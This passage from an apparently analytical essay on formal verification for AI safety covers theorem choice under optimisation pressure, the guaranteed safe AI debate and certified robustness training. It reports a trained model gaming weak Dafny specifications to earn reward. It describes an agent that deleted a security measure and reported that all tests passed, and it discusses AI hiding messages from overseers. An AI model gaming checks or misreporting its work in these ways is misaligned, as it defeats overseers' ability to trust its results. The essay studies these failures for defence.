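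They contrast these with the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. We might instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues say that similar problems arise for the requirement that an AI system never lie.

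The contrast suggests that people find it easy to formalise quantities a program can already measure, while many of their worst fears about AI concern beliefs, intentions and distant consequences. But a handful of examples cannot establish how strong this pattern is. A statement may also be easy to write down and very hard to prove. The absence of exploitable bugs in an operating system is easier to specify than honesty, yet Ammann describes verifying such software as highly labour-intensive. People have done that work anyway because they wanted the result.

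A more direct objection is that an easy statement can sometimes imply the one people care about. Ammann argues, for example, that we could guarantee that a new virus will not infect anyone by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. Predicting exactly how the virus would affect a person would take an enormous simulation. The simpler test is conservative, and would also reject some useful gene therapies. Someone who chooses this kind of statement because it is easier loses some useful products, but does not necessarily prove something less relevant.

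The objection works only if the implication holds in the real world. Someone still has to show that a virus that fails to enter cells by the modelled routes cannot enter by another, because the proof covers only protein pairs. Biologists can at least investigate that. For deception, it is much less clear which measurable property would correspond to the protein test.

### A numerical illustration

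This example uses invented figures to illustrate how much relevance could be lost by selecting theorems for easy proofs. Suppose a chooser has 1,000 candidate theorem statements. Each has an ease score, for how easy it is to prove, and a relevance score, for how much the overseer would learn about their concern from a proof. Both scores follow a standard normal distribution, so the average is 0 and about two thirds of candidates fall between −1 and +1 on each score.

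The highest of 1,000 such scores is about 3.24 on average. If ease and relevance have a correlation of ρ, the easiest candidate has an expected relevance of

ρ × 3.24

which is about −1.6 when ρ is −0.5. The chosen theorem is then typically less relevant than about 95% of the candidates.

Now suppose the chooser adds the two scores and picks the highest total. If the scores are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest total is about 4.58. On average, half of that, about 2.3, comes from relevance. The table compares these rules with some others.

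| What the chooser picks | Correlation of ease and relevance | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The easiest statement | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| The easiest statement | 0 | 0 |
| The easiest statement | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| The highest sum of ease and relevance | 0 | +2.3 |
| The highest sum of ease and relevance | −0.5 | +1.6 |
| The most relevant statement | any | +3.2 |

The outcome depends on the correlation and on whether anyone scores relevance. When the correlation is −0.5, adding relevance to the score changes the result from −1.6 to +1.6. When the correlation is zero, picking the easiest statement is no worse on average than picking at random. The argument's conclusion therefore holds only if choosers give relevance little or no weight, a condition missing from its first four steps.

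Relevance also has to get enough weight. If the chooser adds only a quarter of the relevance score to the ease score, and the two scores have a correlation of −0.5, the expected relevance is still about −0.9. It becomes positive only when the weight exceeds one half. An approval process that gives relevance some weight but mainly rewards finished proofs could therefore still make things worse.

An overseer can't measure relevance exactly, but even rough judgement helps. Suppose the overseer's ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2, twice that of relevance. Adding these ratings to ease still gives an expected relevance of about +0.7. Bias would do more damage than noise. If each extra point of ease raised the overseer's rating by a point, because provable statements seemed more relevant, the expected relevance would fall to zero even without random errors.

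The table leaves out a drawback of choosing the most relevant statement. At a correlation of −0.5, that statement has an expected ease of −1.6 and may be too hard for anyone to prove.

In this example, choosing from more candidates adds pressure and lowers the expected relevance. If the chooser always picks the easiest statement and the correlation is −0.5, the expected relevance is about −0.8 with 10 candidates, −1.6 with 1,000 and −2.4 with a million. A research group will probably never consider a million theorem statements, but an AI system could generate them.

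Pressure does less harm when it has a stopping point. If the chooser takes the first candidate with an ease above 1, the expected relevance is about −0.8, however many candidates remain. In their proposals, Dalrymple and colleagues similarly require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that meeting it relieves the pressure to optimise further. Their rule concerns a system trying to meet a specification, but an overseer could apply it to the chooser by rewarding one adequate proof and nothing beyond it.

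Better automatic provers would let choosers search through more candidate theorems, but they would also make many hard statements provable, giving choosers less reason to avoid them. The second effect would help only with statements that somebody can write down.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The fullest public argument about whether formal methods solve a problem or merely move it concerns guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues' name for a family of proposals with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a weaker quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

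For an AI system that controls a reservoir's pumps, the specification might be that the water never rises above 10 metres, and the world model might describe how the level responds to pumping and rainfall. The verifier would have to show that the water stays within this limit for every rainfall the model allows.

A compact proof about accuracy concerns only a network's inputs and outputs, with no world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people often want to verify outcomes instead. The reservoir's overseer cares about flooding, so a theorem about flooding is more relevant than one about how often the network picks the approved pump setting. But whoever chooses the theorem then has to select a world model as well as a specification, and could make the proof easier by leaving heavy storms out of the model.

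Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would still need convincing that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which to him means asking directly what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen.

Andrew Dickson makes related criticisms in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes at length. Dickson argues that any guarantee will concern a simplified and uncertain representation of the world, at best over short periods. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed. Dickson expects AI to help more with proving theorems than with the earlier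 work of modelling and specification, which he thinks contains many of the greatest difficulties. He also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann answers this question with cryptographic authentication and trusted hardware, which could tie a certificate to a particular system but would not show that the certificate was about the right property.

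Ammann's main reply is that a world model can be inexact and still support a guarantee. The reservoir model can allow any rainfall up to some limit instead of predicting tomorrow's rain. If the water level stays safe across that whole range, the guarantee holds whenever the real rainfall stays within it. Ammann calls this sound overapproximation. She also wants a monitor that compares the running system with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup controller when they diverge.

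Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the model would carry over into the conclusion. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and someone has proved the system safe over n steps within the model, we should believe that the real system will be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The calculation is useful, but someone has to estimate ε, and the proof doesn't help with that.

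A comment below Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds's rejoinder, objects that a monitor would be pointless if people had a guarantee. This seems unfair to the proposal, because the guarantee is conditional on the world model and the monitor is there to detect when that condition fails. The comment's stronger complaint is that advocates describe narrow, well-understood settings when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that they are necessary. The commenter adds that these claims often come from different people, but the complaint still describes fairly precisely how people can credit an easy theorem with the importance of a hard one.

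The argument over machines that synthesise DNA is a good example. Hatfield-Dodds says Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that such machines should formally verify that each sequence is safe for humans, which he thinks would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro denies that they proposed this. He says a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the theorem would be that the machine can make only those sequences. This theorem is much easier to prove because the board judges which sequences are safe.

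The theorem is still useful even if, as Hatfield-Dodds could fairly say, it moves the problem from the machine to the board. If the machine matches its formal description, people can concentrate on the board's judgement and no longer have to worry about whether a rogue AI could get round the board. A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI defends the whole programme on similar grounds, arguing that proofs about the parts of a system and the connections between them confine the remaining errors to the gap between the world and the model and the gap between the world and the specification.

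Relocation therefore helps only if the new question is easier than the old one. It is easier for the reservoir, because engineers have rainfall records and can add a margin. For a chatbot that might deceive its users, the new question would be whether we have an accurate formal model of what people believe and how words change those beliefs, which looks at least as hard as the old one.

The two sides are closer on this point than the tone of the debate suggests. Ammann does not think guaranteed safe AI is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She says the approach is meant to contain an advanced AI while people use it for tasks such as running an electrical grid, not to guide its goals, intentions or thoughts. She argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses.

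For containment, people can sometimes choose a stronger theorem. To stop an AI from hiding a message in a correct answer, Ammann proposes proving that the solution is both correct and unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. Another commenter asks what share of economically valuable work has solutions that people can verify in this way, and how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Neither Ammann's post nor the replies estimate that share. Requiring uniqueness would block one kind of hidden communication, but only in tasks where someone can prove that the solution is unique.

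### What people can do with an explicit statement

If gaming has to happen somewhere, there is a good case for preferring that it happen in the choice of theorem. A formal statement gives every reader the same claim to examine, whereas a persuasive explanation can mislead each reader in a different way. Anyone who could read the accuracy theorem in the opening example would have noticed within minutes that it did not mention deception. Finding a subtle error in a long explanation of the same network might have taken months.

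People can also argue productively about a formal statement. A critic can produce a case that the specification permits and ask whether its author meant to allow it. Ammann contrasts this with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles whose effect on the model's behavior is not entirely clear. She concedes that making a specification explicit doesn't close the gap between it and what people intend, but argues that it lets more people hold the authors to account. Dalrymple and colleagues want societies to set the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation, which requires something definite to deliberate about.

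This benefit extends to parties who do not trust each other. Two companies could agree on a statement, and each could check the other's proof of it. They would have much more trouble agreeing on what counts as a convincing explanation, since either could claim to be unconvinced.

Finally, an overseer can freeze a formal statement before anyone knows which proofs will succeed. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's main outcome in advance so that they can't switch later to whichever outcome looks best. In the numerical example, a statement frozen at random has an expected relevance of 0 instead of −1.6, and one frozen for its relevance does far better. If nobody can prove the frozen statement, the overseer at least knows that the guarantee is missing. Developers can freeze an explanation too, but not the standard by which readers find it convincing, so a system trained to persuade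 those readers will keep getting better at it.

Freezing a statement conflicts with the wish to improve it. Ammann wants people to revise specifications together and keep a record of each version, which seems sensible because the first draft of any specification will probably have gaps. An overseer could freeze one version for each approval decision and allow changes only between decisions. The overseer could then see from the record whether a developer had asked for a weaker statement just after failing to prove a stronger one.

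All these advantages depend on people understanding the specification, which becomes harder as specifications become more ambitious. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0, for none at all, to 7, for one that covers everything people might want in every context. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, and an expert can read them line by line. At level 4, people write the top of the specification in logic but use neural networks to connect some of its terms to the physical world. An overseer could fully understand the logical form of a rule such as "the system never deceives a user", but whether the rule excluded deception would depend on a neural network trained to recognise it. To find out what that network classifies as deceptive, the overseer would again have to interpret a neural network.

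## What happens when systems are rewarded for proving given statements

The compact-proof projects did not reward an AI system for producing proofs, so they provide little evidence about how formal statements hold up under strong optimisation. Verified programming provides more. A model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification, and a verifier accepts or rejects the result. Researchers have begun to train models on the verifier's verdicts.

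Common verifiers include Lean, Dafny and Verus. Lean checks a proof step by step. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer writes the specification alongside the code, and an automatic solver handles most of the logic. A Dafny specification has a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its output. For a method that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition might be that the list is not empty, and the postcondition that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. If Dafny accepts the program, the postcondition holds for every non-empty list. But returning a million for the list 3, 1, 4 would also satisfy this postcondition, because nothing requires the result to be in the list.

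In verified programming, the model writes both the program and the proof, so it can search for whichever program is easiest to verify, whereas someone proving a theorem about an existing network has to work with that network.

### Training a model on a verifier's verdicts

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained an open language model with 7 billion parameters to write verified Dafny programs. The tasks were programming exercises that other researchers had translated into Dafny, with 618 for training and 265 held out for evaluation. For each task, the model received an English description, a formal specification and an empty program body to fill in. The model attempted each training task eight times, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

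An attempt earned 1 point if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and nothing otherwise. Tan had anticipated some ways to cheat, so attempts earned nothing if they used "assume false", from which Dafny's solver can derive anything, or the annotation that switches verification off. Attempts that changed the precondition or postcondition also earned nothing, so the model couldn't gain points by weakening the statement it was given.

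The average score on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. Since a program that merely compiles earns 0.1, an average of 0.581 means between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. With further training, the held-out score fell to 0.539 while the score on training tasks reached 0.752, which looks like ordinary overfitting. Anyone who saw only these scores would probably conclude that the model had learned to write verified programs.

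Tan then read the model's attempts at five held-out tasks, which the training software had saved at regular intervals. The attempts quickly became very short, often a single line or a call to a function that the task already supplied. The model also began giving nearly the same text for a task from one checkpoint to the next.

In the Cowbell Packing task, the program should compute a particular number from two whole numbers and a list. The postcondition required only that the result be at least zero. The model wrote a program that just set the result to zero. Dafny correctly accepted it, and it earned the full point.

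In another task, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, ab − a − b + 1, from the farm's dimensions a and b. The model's program called the helper and returned its value. Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but an overseer should treat them differently. The theorem about the cowbell program is almost worthless, whereas the farm program returns the right answer for every permitted input. The theorem about the farm program is therefore as strong as it needs to be, and the only problem is that the model appears more skilled than it is.

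Tan identified a third pattern, in which the model collected the 0.1 points by settling on templates that compiled but didn't verify. This is a fault in the scoring, not in the specifications.

We don't know how common the problem was, because Tan presents the five tasks as a diagnosis and doesn't report what share of the 265 held-out tasks had weak specifications, or how much of the rise in score came from them. The thesis defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that altered the specification or used a forbidden construct. The cowbell program did neither, so it would count as a success even under the thesis's strict definition. This kind of check stops a model from tampering with the statement but doesn't test whether the statement was worth proving.

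### Why training favours weak statements

Nobody asked Tan's model to choose among statements, yet the training method gave some of them much more influence than others. It compares the eight attempts at a task with one another, so it learns nothing from a task when all eight earn the same score. If each attempt verifies independently with probability p, then, leaving partial credit aside, the chance that K attempts include both successes and failures is

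1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

Suppose that early in training the model finds a valid program once in 20 attempts when the specification is weak, and once in 1,000 when it is demanding. With eight attempts at each task, the model learns something from the weak one about 34% of the time and from the demanding one about 0.8% of the time. It therefore learns from the weak task roughly 40 times as often, and that task trains it to write short programs that exploit loose postconditions.

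The figures in this example are invented, but Tan's model did start from a held-out score of 0.022, when it could verify almost nothing. In the argument about the choice of theorem, pressure acts through a person or system that prefers easy statements. Here the arithmetic of training produced the same preference. The model stops learning from the weak tasks once it solves them reliably, but by then it has learned the habit.

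### What changed after filtering

Tan's remedy was to remove bad tasks. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task in a larger benchmark of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the same source as the original training set. The 71% rejected of these 677 isn't an estimate of how many specifications were weak, because the filter also removed tasks that were too easy or leaked the answer.

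Tan first used the original training method on the filtered tasks. A later run used a 30-billion-parameter model, which could make up to four attempts at each task and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. These are the results on held-out tasks.

| Training run | Measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | Average score | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks | Average score | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
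| Filtered tasks, larger model, four attempts | Share verified | 0.054 | 0.325 | 0.311 |

In the thesis abstract, the verified pass rate on filtered tasks rises from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is an average score that includes partial credit. A model could score about the same if nearly all its programs compiled but none verified. Tan also cautions that the last run changed the model, the scoring and the number of attempts at once. The cleaner comparison is within that run, where the verified pass rate rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Little of this gain came from learning to use the error messages. In a sample of 320 held-out episodes, 87 of the 90 verified programs were first attempts.

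The drop in scores after filtering fits the view that much of the original gain came from exploitable tasks, but it doesn't prove it, because the tasks left after filtering were also harder. Tan also doesn't report how many of the programs verified in the last run would satisfy a user. Tan concludes that reinforcement learning "faithfully amplifies whatever objective the verifier exposes", and concedes that the automatic checks can't fully detect specifications that are too weak.

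### When a model writes the statement

In Tan's experiments, people had set the specifications in advance, and the model exploited existing weaknesses in them. A model that writes its own specification could introduce the weakness itself, which is closer to the worry about choosing theorems. Several studies from 2026 measure how well language models write specifications. Most asked the model for its best specification and offered no reward for an easy one, so they mainly show how often specifications are inadequate before anyone has optimised against them.

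In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models an English requirement and a C program that was supposed to meet it, and asked for a formal specification. They used 500 correct programs and 903 incorrect ones, all written by people for programming contests, and did not tell the models which were which. An incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification. For each model, the researchers' automatic tests classed the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. The tests are a rough measure, since they agreed only moderately with human judgement and left many of the most complex specifications unclassified.

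The verifier's verdicts don't depend on those labels. The table gives the share of programs that passed verification against the specification the model wrote. The last column, calculated from those shares, gives the chance that a program that passed is correct, assuming half of all programs are correct.

| Model writing the specification | Correct programs that passed | Incorrect programs that passed | Chance that a passing program is correct |
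|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 61% |

All these passes rest on valid proofs, but their value as evidence that the program does what the requirement asks depends heavily on which model wrote the statement. A pass is fairly good evidence when GPT-5.5 wrote it, but when GPT-5.4-mini did, a pass raises the probability that the program meets the requirement only from 50% to 61%.

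Across the three models, incorrect programs passed in 185 cases. Wang and colleagues classed the specification as misled in 111 of them, meaning that it described what the faulty program did instead of what the program was required to do. They classed the specifications in the other 74 as too weak to expose the fault. A misled specification may be precise and detailed, so an overseer who checks only for vacuous statements will miss it.

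In one example from the same study, the arguably more faithful specification was harder to prove. The requirement defines a diamond of cells that grows in stages, where each stage adds all the cells that share a side with the previous one, and asks how many cells there are at stage n. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied this formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it at once. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a specification that followed the stage-by-stage definition. Verification then failed because the proof needed an argument by induction that the automatic solver couldn't find.

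Something similar happened across all the correct programs. Specifications written from the code alone passed 22.7% of the time, those written from the code and the requirement 18.5%, and those written from the requirement and only the program's input and output format 9.3%. A developer who rewarded specifications for passing would therefore train the model to rely less on the requirement, at least with these models and this verifier. This is some of the most direct evidence that the statements easiest to prove can differ systematically from the ones people want.

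Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their specifications over several rounds, using the verifier's feedback and a second model as judge. The judge could stop the process even when verification had failed, since a faulty program should fail. For incorrect programs, the share of faithful specifications rose from 25% to 29% across the three models. For GPT-5.5, however, the share peaked after the first revision and then declined. Wang and colleagues suggest that further revision may make the specification match the faulty code more closely. This is a small effect in one model, but we would expect it if verifier feedback rewards agreement with the program.

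### How bad are model-written specifications?

Other studies report very different rates, partly because they measure different things. For *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 164 short programming exercises. They substituted known inputs and outputs into each specification, asked a model to prove that the specification accepted the right outputs, and also looked for proofs that it accepted wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced 46 specifications that passed (28%).

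This seems to agree with Wang and colleagues' figure of a quarter, but the failures were different. Many specifications didn't compile, and for many others the prover couldn't complete the proofs. When Yang and colleagues gave the same prover specifications written by human experts, only 50 of the 164 passed the stage with right outputs. No model-written specification that accepted every right output was found to accept a wrong one. The main weakness they found was the models' inability to write the formal language correctly, which does an overseer little harm because the checker reports it. However, they used only ten wrong outputs for each exercise, and attempted a proof only when a model judged that the specification would accept a wrong output, so subtler weaknesses could have escaped.

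Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, studied assertions, conditions placed inside a program that a computer checks as it runs. The largest model they prompted, with 32 billion parameters, wrote assertions with valid syntax about 90% of the time. It scored 63% on whether the assertions held when a correct program ran, and only 26% on whether they caught deliberately introduced bugs. A typical useless assertion is that a list has a length of at least zero. They improved these scores substantially by training on assertions that had passed both kinds of test. This required reference programs that each passed more than 30 tests, and faulty variants of those programs.

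The most encouraging result comes from *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), a system that looks for contradictions between a programming task and its tests, in part by writing a formal specification from the task's description. On 187 competition-style exercises that had specifications written by people, Lean could prove that 180 of the system's specifications were equivalent to the human ones. So on some sets of small, self-contained and clearly described tasks, models can write faithful specifications almost every time. Wang and colleagues had set a harder test by showing the model a plausible but faulty program.

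AI systems that prove mathematical theorems raise a similar question about who writes the statement. Tan notes that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a frontier result of Peter Scholze, a team of experts needed a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean. Tan also mentions that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle has both formalised and proved open problems posed by Paul Erdős. As in Pollack's example of Fermat's last theorem, a mathematician still has to compare the formal statement with the original, because a missing condition could turn an open problem into an easy one. Erdős's wording is on record, so other mathematicians can check the comparison.

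### Rewarding stronger specifications

A model that earns reward whenever its specification verifies can collect the reward by writing a postcondition that is always true. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed to prevent this. The models receive a working Dafny program with its specification deleted and have to write a new one.

Let P be the set of input-output pairs that the program can produce, and S the set that the specification allows. Verification establishes that

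P ⊆ S

or in words, that the specification allows everything the program does. An always-true postcondition passes because S then contains every possible pair. A precise specification should also satisfy S ⊆ P, so that it allows nothing else. Dafny doesn't check this second condition, and in general nobody has an automatic way to decide it.

Huang and colleagues estimate it with tests. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and the model then suggests plausible wrong outputs. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 gives 5, and wrong outputs might include 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For an empty list the program returns −1, and a wrong output might be 99. A specification might cover only non-empty lists and require only that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. This specification rejects 3 but allows 14, 100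 and 99, so it scores one out of four.

Producing readable code earns 0.05 points, compiling another 0.15 and verifying another 0.30. The remaining 0.50 is multiplied by the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. Without a further rule, an always-true postcondition would earn 0.50, while a serious specification that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20, so a model could easily learn to prefer the empty one. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to plainly vacuous specifications, including those with a false precondition, which cover no inputs. They also give zero to attempts that alter the program or assume what they should prove. Less obvious cases are left to the tests on wrong outputs. The cowbell postcondition, for example, is not plainly vacuous, because it forbids negative results.

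In one of their examples, a program searches a list for a name. The original specification in the dataset required only that if the program reports a match, a match exists. A program that always reported no match would satisfy it, just as returning zero satisfied the cowbell specification. It rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs. Huang and colleagues compared their method with one that gives full reward for any specification provably at least as strong as the original. The model trained that way added a clause covering only the first item in the list. The resulting specification rejected 5 of 8, and a stronger one would have earned no more reward. The model trained with SpecRL wrote a specification that covered the whole list and rejected all 8.

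On a separate set of 232 longer programs, with eight tries at each, this training raised the verification rate of a model with 7 billion parameters from 11.2% to 16.8%. Its score for rejecting wrong outputs rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. These gains are encouraging, but the model still failed to reject most wrong outputs. In another experiment, removing the reward for verifying made a smaller model reject more wrong outputs, but its verification rate fell below that of the model with no reinforcement learning. A specification that forbids every output also rejects all the wrong ones, so rejection can't be the only target.

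Huang and colleagues built more than 58,000 of these tests for about $250. The tests are cheap because they use the program's own outputs as the right answers, which also limits what they can establish. If a program meant to return the largest number has a bug and returns the second-largest, the method will reward a specification that demands the second-largest number and will treat the true maximum as a wrong output. Huang and colleagues state that they measure how tightly a specification describes the program, and that the method cannot capture intentions absent from the code.

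### Looking for broken tasks in advance

Another approach is to inspect the task before any system tries to solve it. Biyani and Dvijotham built SpecGuard for coding tasks in which the tests contradict the description. An agent given such a task may satisfy the tests at the user's expense. In one of their examples, the description required an agent to preserve a security measure that resets a session identifier, but somebody had changed a test to require the opposite. The agent deleted the security measure and reported that all tests passed.

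SpecGuard uses three language-model agents. The first writes a formal specification from the description and the code without seeing the tests, so that a corrupted test can't influence it. The second translates the tests into Lean, and the third connects the two translations. Lean then tries to confirm that no program f could satisfy both, which we can write as

¬∃f [Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)]

Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated SpecGuard on 349 real programming tasks whose tests they had deliberately corrupted. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard flagged 57% of the tasks as contradictory, wrongly cleared 8%, and returned no verdict on the remaining 35%. In 51% of all the tasks, it both flagged a contradiction and produced a proof that Lean accepted. When they asked the same model to judge directly whether each task was contradictory, it wrongly cleared 40%. But SpecGuard raised more false alarms, flagging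 6% of the uncorrupted tasks compared with 2% for the direct judge. It also flagged 9 of 22 genuine contradictions that they had collected from public code repositories.

The proofs are about the translations, so someone still has to check whether the translations match the originals. The researchers read 60 of the formalisations behind successful proofs and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. None of the wrong verdicts they examined came from Lean's proof checking, and most came from the step that connects the two translations.

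SpecGuard would not have caught Cowbell Packing. A program that solves the intended task also returns a number that is at least zero, so the description and the postcondition don't contradict each other. To expose a weak statement we would need to search for a program that passes the formal test but violates the description:

∃f [Test(f) ∧ ¬Spec(f)]

The program that always returns zero is an example. SpecGuard doesn't run this search, though someone could probably adapt its parts for it. The search would still depend on a faithful formal version of the description. SpecGuard treats the English description as the authority on what people want, so if someone tampers with it or leaves out something important, SpecGuard has nothing better to compare the tests with.

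### How far this applies to theorems about networks

Results from verified programming strongly support the worry that a system under optimisation can exploit a weak statement, even when the checker is sound, the statement is fixed and nobody means to cheat. There is less evidence that systems rewarded for proofs will write weak statements themselves. Wang and colleagues found that specifications copied from code were easier to verify, but they didn't train models to produce them. Huang and colleagues expected their models to drift towards vacuous specifications, but they penalised this from the start and report no run without the penalty.

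The cowbell trick also has no direct counterpart in a compact proof about a finished network. Tan's model could write any program, but someone proving a theorem about existing weights can't replace them with a network that always outputs zero. They could still choose a weaker theorem, or a developer could train the network to suit the theorem, as already happens with robustness certificates.

Misled specifications, as Wang and colleagues call them, may be the more relevant danger. Suppose an overseer asks an AI system to study a network and then propose a theorem about the network's honesty. If the system behaves like the models in that study, it may describe what the network already does, including any deception, and prove that description true. For example, if the network tells users and developers the same lie, the system might define honesty as giving both groups the same answers. The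 theorem would be precise and true, with a tight bound, and it would score highly on SpecRL's tests because it fits the network so well.

All the automatic checks compare the statement with something outside it. SpecRL uses a trusted program, Le-Anh and colleagues use trusted programs and faulty variants of them, and SpecGuard uses a trusted description. An overseer could easily supply any of these for the networks that find the largest number in a list, because a few lines of code give the right answer for every input. No such program exists for honesty. An overseer could supply the description "the model does not deceive its users", but SpecGuard only handles behaviour that a formal specification can express as a relation between inputs and outputs. The same false answer to the same input could be a lie or a mistake, depending partly on what the model has represented internally.

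Yang and colleagues note that their method can work without a reference program, using a description and a set of examples that a specification should accept or reject. This seems the most promising idea to borrow. An overseer could collect networks deliberately trained to deceive, along with comparable networks they had good reason to think honest, and check which ones a proposed theorem holds for. If someone can prove the theorem about matching answers for a network trained to tell everybody the same lie, the theorem is too weak, for the same reason the cowbell postcondition was.

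A test like this can show that a theorem is bad but not that it is good enough. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own tests, which are finite and may miss a gap. For an ordinary program, an engineer can add tests by running it on more inputs and inventing more wrong outputs. An overseer would have to find new kinds of deceptive network, and the ones people know how to build may not resemble a network that learned to deceive without anyone intending it. If developers used the same collection of deceptive networks to train systems that propose theorems, those systems could learn to write statements that rule out the known deceptive networks and little else.

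## Training a network to fit a chosen certificate

When a proof about a finished network fails, a developer can keep the statement and change the network. Researchers have done this with image classifiers since about 2018, so we have years of evidence on how training towards a fixed theorem affects a network.

The theorem concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. For example, an altered photograph of a cat may look the same to a person, but the network now labels it a dog.

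### Local robustness and how to prove it

A network is locally robust at an input x if it predicts the same class for every input within some distance ε of x. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write this as

∀x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ f(x) = f(x′)

where f(x) is the predicted class. Most work on certified training measures distance by the largest change to any single colour value in the image. These values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 allows each one to move up or down by two steps. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, each image has 3,072 values. Counting whole steps alone, there are about 5³⁰⁷², or 10²¹⁴⁷, permitted versions of one picture, so nobody can check them one by one.

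A network that labels every image "cat" satisfies this definition. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which they can prove the network predicts the correct class throughout the permitted region. The network that labels every image "cat" would score only 10% on CIFAR-10.

A verifier can prove robustness with interval bound propagation, a fast but crude method that starts with the range of each input value and calculates a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds these two results. The method gives the total a range of −4 to 4, but the total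 equals 2x₁, so it always lies between −2 and 2. The method overestimates the range because it ignores that both results depend on the same x₂.

CROWN, a method that takes more computation, tracks how later quantities depend on the original inputs and gets the exact range in this example. If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases by whether a particular neuron outputs zero, and bound each case separately. This eventually settles the question, but the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

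At the last layer, the verifier calculates the smallest possible lead of the correct class's score over each wrong class's score. If all these leads are above zero, the verifier certifies the image.

### Adding the bound to the loss

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's loss on the training images. Certified training adds a term that depends on the verifier's bounds. One common version is

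(1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_ver

Here L_adv is the loss on the most damaging altered image an attack found. It can underestimate the worst case because the attack may have missed a more damaging image. L_ver is the loss computed from the verifier's most pessimistic leads, so it can overestimate the worst case. The number α sets the balance between the two losses. Training with L_adv alone is adversarial training, which gives no guarantee.

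Suppose the correct class leads by 3 on an unaltered image, the best attack reduces the lead to 1, and the interval method can't rule out a lead of −4. The network may well be robust here, but the verifier can't prove it, so L_ver is large. Training then adjusts the weights to narrow the intervals, so it rewards the network for being easy to bound with the interval method as well as for resisting attacks.

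Surprisingly, the crudest bounds work best for this kind of training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to their relative smoothness, which makes them easier to optimise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that training on intervals also produces networks for which the interval method overestimates less. Training therefore changes the network so that a crude proof method describes it fairly well.

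### What the certificates cost

De Palma compared certified networks with adversarially trained networks of the same design. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under a strong set of standard attacks. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images because verifying the adversarially trained networks is so slow.

| Images and ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
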